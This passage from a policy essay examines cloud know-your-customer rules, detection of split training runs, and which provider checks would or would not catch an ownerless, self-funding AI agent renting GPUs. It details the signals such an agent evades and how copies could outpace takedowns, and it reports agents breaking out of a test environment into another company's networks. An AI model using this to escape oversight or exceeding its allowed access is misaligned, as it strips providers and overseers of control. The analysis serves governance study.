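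The November rule has a narrow purpose, and some researchers want identity checks for a broader one. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should make these providers run KYC schemes because the most capable AI models need huge amounts of computing. A government that can't watch every programmer can watch the few places that sell computing on that scale. Their scheme has four parts:

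- a threshold, adjusted over time, that covers developers of the most advanced models and as few others as possible;
- clear rules on what records providers keep and which high-risk customers they report;
- a government body with enough expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it;
- agreements with other countries, so that the rules are similar elsewhere.

Commerce's proposal three months later had no such threshold for its identity checks, and most of the industry's complaints follow from that. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a covered service was far too broad, and said a provider can't reliably verify foreigners without collecting and keeping information from everybody, including Americans. Providers that made mistakes would face large fines and possibly criminal penalties, and the proposal had no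 safe harbour to protect companies that followed a set of specified steps.

The privacy objection is hard to answer because each provider would hold identity records on millions of people who had done nothing suspicious. Railway's break-in in October shows what thieves can take from a hosting company. Commerce seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked whether providers should securely delete the data of customers who turn out to be American.

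Checking only customers who spend above a threshold would reduce both the cost and the amount of data collected. Suppose a provider gets 100,000 signups a month, a check costs $2, and 3 percent of honest customers fail it or give up. Checking everyone costs $200,000 and drives away about 3,000 people. If only 500 customers spend more than $10,000 a month, checking just those costs $1,000 and drives away about 15. Customers that large usually have a contract and a sales contact already, so the provider would have some information about them before the check. Everybody below the threshold would stay unidentified, including an AI agent with no owner that rents a few servers.

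In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF doubted that the scheme would catch the people it was meant for, and warned that the paperwork would divert money and attention from finding real attacks. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to stay hidden in its victims' networks for a long time. The example is only partly relevant, because it doesn't show how the group would cope with an identity check when renting servers. But ITIF's doubt is justified for hijacked cloud accounts, because their honest owners would have passed the check.

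Customers can also go elsewhere. When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, some commenters warned that its planned power to restrict accounts from particular countries would send foreign customers to foreign providers. The 2024 proposal also excludes American providers' own foreign subsidiaries. Egan and Heim propose international agreement, which is slow. The November 2026 rule instead attaches its duties to the chips, so a data centre in another country has to follow them if it wants American hardware. This works for customers who need hundreds of advanced GPUs, but someone who needs one ordinary server can rent it almost anywhere.

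### One large job split across many accounts

Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. In banking, structuring means dividing a large deposit into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether providers could detect a similar practice in computing, in which a developer avoids a reporting rule by splitting the training of a powerful model across several accounts or providers.

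Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support training at the largest scale.
- Providers can record what hardware each job uses, for how long, and how much data moves between machines, without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers run KYC checks, so they know which customer is behind each job.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer numbers in place of names.
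- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months. If detection forces the work to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as a success, because the model will be out of date.

The first of two algorithms sorts jobs by total calculations, calculations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as such or all three measurements reach their thresholds, "potentially training" if only one or two do, and "non-training" if none do. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 calculations for a single job, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which Biden's order required developers to report.

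An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second at its peak. A customer with eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 calculations. A customer with 64 would need six months, but fast links between those 64 might be enough for the middle label to apply.

The second algorithm combines one customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, it marks the customer for inspection.

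The speed limit makes very small pieces easier to catch. Suppose the limit is the speed at which 10^26 calculations would take three years, or about 10^18 a second. A developer who wants the model in 100 days has to run the calculations 11 times that fast. Cutting the job into shorter pieces doesn't change the speed, so each piece still exceeds the limit.

Seferis and Fist give similar arguments about the other tricks they considered. A developer can add fake activity to disguise training, but this only increases the measurements. A developer who splits the job between different places normally has to send huge updates between them after every training step. Researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold cut would leave enough traffic to detect. Their method fails if developers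 learn to train the parts almost independently and join them at the end.

Seferis and Fist support these claims with arguments and did not test the algorithms on real jobs. They note that the public records of cloud workloads don't resemble the largest training runs. They also accept many false alarms, because few customers work at this scale and they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. They cite estimates that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so the thresholds would need to be lowered regularly. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 calculations to train in 2023 would need less than 4 × 10^24 in 2026.

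The third assumption is the least secure. Seferis and Fist write that providers are already required to keep track of customer identity, and list names, billing addresses and card data among the evidence. In the United States, the rule that would require this for foreign customers is still a proposal. A billing address that matches a card also doesn't establish who is using the account. Their second algorithm adds up the jobs under a given customer number. If one developer holds ten accounts in the names of ten companies, and nobody has identified the owners, the algorithm will treat the developer as ten customers.

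## How the controls would treat an agent that always pays

When a developer splits a job across ten accounts, providers can compare those accounts. Suppose instead that an ownerless agent rents four GPUs for six months through a single account with a large cloud provider. At $3 an hour each, the GPUs cost $288 a day, or $8,640 every 30 days. The agent runs its own language model on them and earns its money from lawful work, such as translating product manuals. It pays every bill on time, disputes no charges and harms no other customer.

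In the scheme of Qu and colleagues, this agent funds itself but can't yet copy itself, so closing its one account would stop it.

### Which signals the provider would get

The signals depend partly on who opened the account. In one version of the case, a person opened it with an ordinary credit card, rented the GPUs, set the agent to work and then died. The agent's earnings still go into the bank account that pays the card. In the other, the agent opened the account itself. The table lists the controls in roughly the order a customer meets them.

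| Control | Signal it needs | Person opened the account, then died | Agent opened the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and phone check | Throwaway address, overused number | Absent | Unknown |
| Device and network check | Data-centre connection, familiar device | Absent | Present |
| Behaviour on the signup page | Form filled in at machine speed | Absent | Present, if there is a form |
| Links between accounts | Shared card, phone or device | Absent | Absent |
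| Authorization and address match | Declined card, mismatched details | Absent | Unknown |
| Payment risk score | Features common in past fraud | Absent | Unknown |
| Payment-method rules | Prepaid or virtual card, cryptocurrency | Absent | Unknown |
| Review of GPU requests | Short history, doubtful purpose | Absent | Present at first |
| Billing alerts | Spending unlike the account's past | Absent | Absent |
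| Monitoring of machine use | Mining, attacks on others | Absent | Absent |
| Disputes and unpaid bills | Chargeback, failed charge | Absent | Absent |
| Sanctions screening | Listed name or wallet | Absent | Absent |
| Identity check | No person to verify | Absent, unless the provider checks again | Present, if the provider checks |

When the owner has died, the provider gets no signal, because the name, card and address were genuine when the owner entered them and neither the machines nor the bills changed afterwards.

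When the agent opens an account, the provider can tell that software filled in the form from a data centre and that a new customer wants GPUs. An agent shopping for its owner would produce the same signals. The four unknowns depend on the details the agent gives. If it gives another person's card or identity, it is committing third-party fraud and no longer fits the case.

Only the identity check looks for a responsible person, and US cloud providers mostly don't have to run one.

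### Stopped by accident

The provider could still stop the agent by mistake, as it sometimes stops honest customers. Apart from the identity check, the table has twelve controls. Suppose each wrongly flags 2 percent of good customers, and a flag from one control makes a flag from another no more likely. Then

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^12 = 1 − 0.785 = 21.5%

More than one good customer in five would set off at least one control, although each control is wrong about only one in fifty.

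In practice the mistakes aren't independent. A programmer who works abroad through a VPN may fail the network check, get a poor payment score and have trouble with the card, all for the same reason. Suppose one good customer in ten has unusual habits of this kind, and each control flags 11 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. The average is still 2 percent, but the result changes:

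| How the mistakes are spread | Good customers flagged at least once |
|---|---|
| Evenly and independently | 21.5% |
| Mostly on the unusual tenth | 17.8% overall: 75% of the unusual tenth and 11% of the rest |
| On the same 2 percent every time | 2% |

When several checks wrongly flag the same customers, fewer customers are flagged in total, but those with unusual habits get most of the flags. An agent that opened its own account from a data centre would probably be among them. If an agent used a dead person's account, that account would have passed the signup checks years ago, like any other old customer's.

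Providers often question a flagged customer instead of closing the account. Suppose a provider asks one flagged customer in five for an identity document, and nine in ten honest customers send one. If the checks' mistakes are independent, the provider asks 4.3 percent of good customers for a document and loses 0.43 percent of all good customers. An ownerless agent has no document of its own, so it would lose its account every time the provider asked. Checks that weren't designed to find such agents would therefore stop them about ten times as often as they stopped honest people. The provider still wouldn't know it had found an agent, because 430 out of 100,000 honest customers would also have sent no document.

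### When a payment fails

The agent's payments depend on companies that can stop them. If a relative tells the bank that the cardholder has died, the bank will normally block the card, and the next monthly charge will fail. The provider is then owed up to $8,640. If nobody supplies another card, the provider will stop the machines, as it would for any unpaid bill. It might learn about the death only if it tried to collect the debt.

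An issuer can also block a card because a charge looks suspicious. The cardholder can usually get the block lifted by confirming the purchase, but if the cardholder has died, nobody can properly confirm it for them.

If the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, it matters who else can use the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for agents that copy themselves:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns.
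- All the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money.
- Each copy has a private wallet but sends part of its surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer, as a kind of tax.

They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Investigators could follow that money to a person, who might then be held responsible for the agent. If police arrested that person and seized a shared wallet, the agent's next payment could fail. An agent with its own wallet would avoid this problem, but it would have nobody to cover its bills in a month when it earned too little to pay them.

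### Funnull's rented addresses

A provider may also close an account for reasons other than payment, such as an abuse report. Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, ran a content delivery network, which serves websites from machines close to their visitors. Many of the sites it served were fake investment platforms. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, American victims of sites linked to Funnull reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

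*Infrastructure Laundering*, by the security company Silent Push, reports that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 network addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Silent Push traced them through public domain-name records. Each scam site's name pointed to a second name, which pointed to a third, which pointed to the rented addresses. Many sites shared the same few intermediate names, so looking up those names produced a list of the addresses in use. In December 2024, nearly 40 percent of the addresses in Funnull's network belonged to Amazon or Microsoft.

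Sources disagree on whether Funnull paid for the addresses. The U.S. Treasury says Funnull bought them in bulk from major cloud companies. Amazon told Silent Push that the customer obtained them by fraud and "never actually pays". KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported in January that Amazon wouldn't specify whether the accounts involved hijacking, stolen cards or something else. Amazon is best placed to know whether it was paid, but it was also responding to a suggestion that it profited from scams. Its account fits the finding that most of the addresses lasted a few weeks at most, since a charge to a customer who never pays should soon fail.

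Some addresses lasted much longer. Funnull had been renting from Microsoft since at least 2021. In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Silent Push no longer saw Microsoft addresses in the network but still saw Amazon's, including one that had apparently been there since 2023. Amazon replied that it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year.

The Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May 2025. A US company that keeps serving a sanctioned customer can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. After the sanctions, Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* warned that some companies might still have Liu as a customer. In April 2026, its *Post-Sanction Persistence* reported that the group was still getting accounts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, through front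 companies and people who supplied accounts for it. One Amazon address had stayed linked to the group's network for seven consecutive months in 2025. If the account behind it lasted as long, somebody was probably paying the bills, perhaps an honest customer whose account the group had hijacked.

Funnull resembles the test agent only in that the providers struggled to see who was using their machines. Funnull had human owners, used many accounts and may not have paid. Unlike the test agent, it ran scams that created victims who complained and thousands of websites that outsiders could study.

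### The accounts behind model distillation

Another group of hidden customers bought answers from Anthropic's Claude language models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese AI companies of using networks of fraudulent accounts to get access for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

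That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic exposed the earlier campaigns by comparing accounts. Variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Network addresses and technical details sent with the requests connected the accounts to particular companies, and in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, which helped link them whether or not the payments were good.

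These customers paid only in part. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes resale services that used fake or stolen cards and stolen API keys. It also describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used and that were paid for with virtual cards. Some of those accounts may have been paid for in full.

Anthropic sometimes detected campaigns quickly. It found MiniMax's before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and it sent its letter about Alibaba five days after the last day covered by its count. Removing the accounts took longer. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic moved to a second, and Anthropic eventually counted more than 151 million exchanges from May to July.

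In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data taken by around 90 to 99 percent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for Anthropic's classifiers. Twelve independent checks with a rate of 0.1 percent would flag 1.2 percent of good customers instead of 21.5 percent. However, a customer may send thousands of requests, so classifiers with even a low rate per request could wrongly flag some customers repeatedly.

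The accounts with virtual cards are closer to the test case than Funnull is, because each made modest use of the service and may have paid for it. But companies controlled them, and Anthropic could compare their requests. A provider that rents out GPUs can normally see how heavily they are used, but not what the customer's software writes. One agent translating manuals on one account also wouldn't produce thousands of matching requests.

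Anthropic's identity checks could still affect an agent that always pays if it bought answers from Claude. The company can require identification when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide identification. A wrongly suspected agent couldn't satisfy the request by showing that it had paid every bill.

### Could an agent keep up the payments?

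So far we have assumed that the agent has enough money, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for a fully self-sovereign agent already exist, including wallets controlled by software, ways to rent servers automatically, and agents that can do paid work.

Their evidence on earnings is weaker than their evidence on technology. They cite a 2025 test of real freelance projects in which agents completed about 2.5 percent to a professional standard, but agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a poor guide to their present skill. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, about a tenth of the $2,016 weekly cost of the four GPUs in the test case. But one system could reportedly run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, so the same income might support a much cheaper agent.

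An agent that can do a job still needs accounts to get paid. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has difficulty using banks because it has no identity as a natural person. Their blogging agent earned its money through a platform, and a person had built it. An agent can hold cryptocurrency in a wallet, but a client who needs an invoice would still have no one to contract with. The agent would have to find enough clients who accepted this to cover every bill.

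An agent with a 95 percent chance of covering each monthly bill, independently of the others, would have a 74 percent chance of paying six in a row (0.95^6) and a 29 percent chance of paying for two years without a miss. Savings would improve these odds. Without savings, many self-funding agents would eventually seem to a provider like any other customer who had run out of money.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could fund itself by being profitable in one narrow field or by working only from time to time. That answers the claim that self-funding is impossible, but an agent that works only occasionally would have trouble paying to run four GPUs for six months.

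Copying could make up for some failures. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a family of copies to survive as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start working and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut them down. If providers closed two copies a month, the family would need to add more than two. Funnull's human operators kept their network running in much the same way, by getting new accounts as fast as providers closed the old ones. But each new account has to go through signup, where the provider can compare it with the others.

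Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and thinks today's best models may already have the abilities they need. He says he has met people, some of them well resourced, who intend to release such agents. He expects competition to push down the price of online gig work until agents earn just enough to keep running, and he suspects that many would turn to crime to earn more. An agent that did would no longer fit the test case, and its victims might report it.

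Ball opposes a complete ban because it would shut lawful agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime. Ball would instead have agents carry permanent identifiers. Most agents would be traceable to a human user, and those without a user would have identifiers of their own, so companies could refuse agents that committed crimes and do business with the rest. Ball also thinks anonymous AWS accounts probably should not have access to large-scale computing, though four GPUs might fall below any such limit. The identifiers would give a provider the signal missing from the table, but Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system.

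*The Agent Economy* (2026) is more enthusiastic and describes a future in which agents are economic peers of humans, have wallets and identities independent of any human operator, and build reputations through public records of their past work. Such a record could help a provider predict whether an agent would pay, but it wouldn't give the provider anyone to hold responsible if the agent caused harm. Qu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a limited legal status under which an agent could be sued or fined and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. They would also keep developers and others who benefit from the agent liable, so that those people couldn't use the agent to avoid responsibility.

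### Has any agent done this?

There appears to be no documented case of an ownerless agent opening a cloud account and paying the bill itself. The nearest examples are experiments that people set up. One is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues count it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent built to generate revenue.

According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the agents in Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund their running costs and create successors, some of which have died out under market pressure. They run on hardware that can seal an agent's secret keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. This is the closest known case of agents paying their own costs. But people built and launched the system, and it runs on a specialized blockchain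 network, so it doesn't show how an ordinary cloud provider's signup and billing checks would treat such an agent. Qu and colleagues add that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually selling novelty tokens, which a change in one platform's rules could end.

Agents that escape their owners' control don't always look for new machines either. Hyperdimensional discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and didn't try to obtain any others, so OpenAI could still have switched them off.

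The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. If an agent had rented GPUs and paid for them as in the test case, the provider's records would show a customer in good standing, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.
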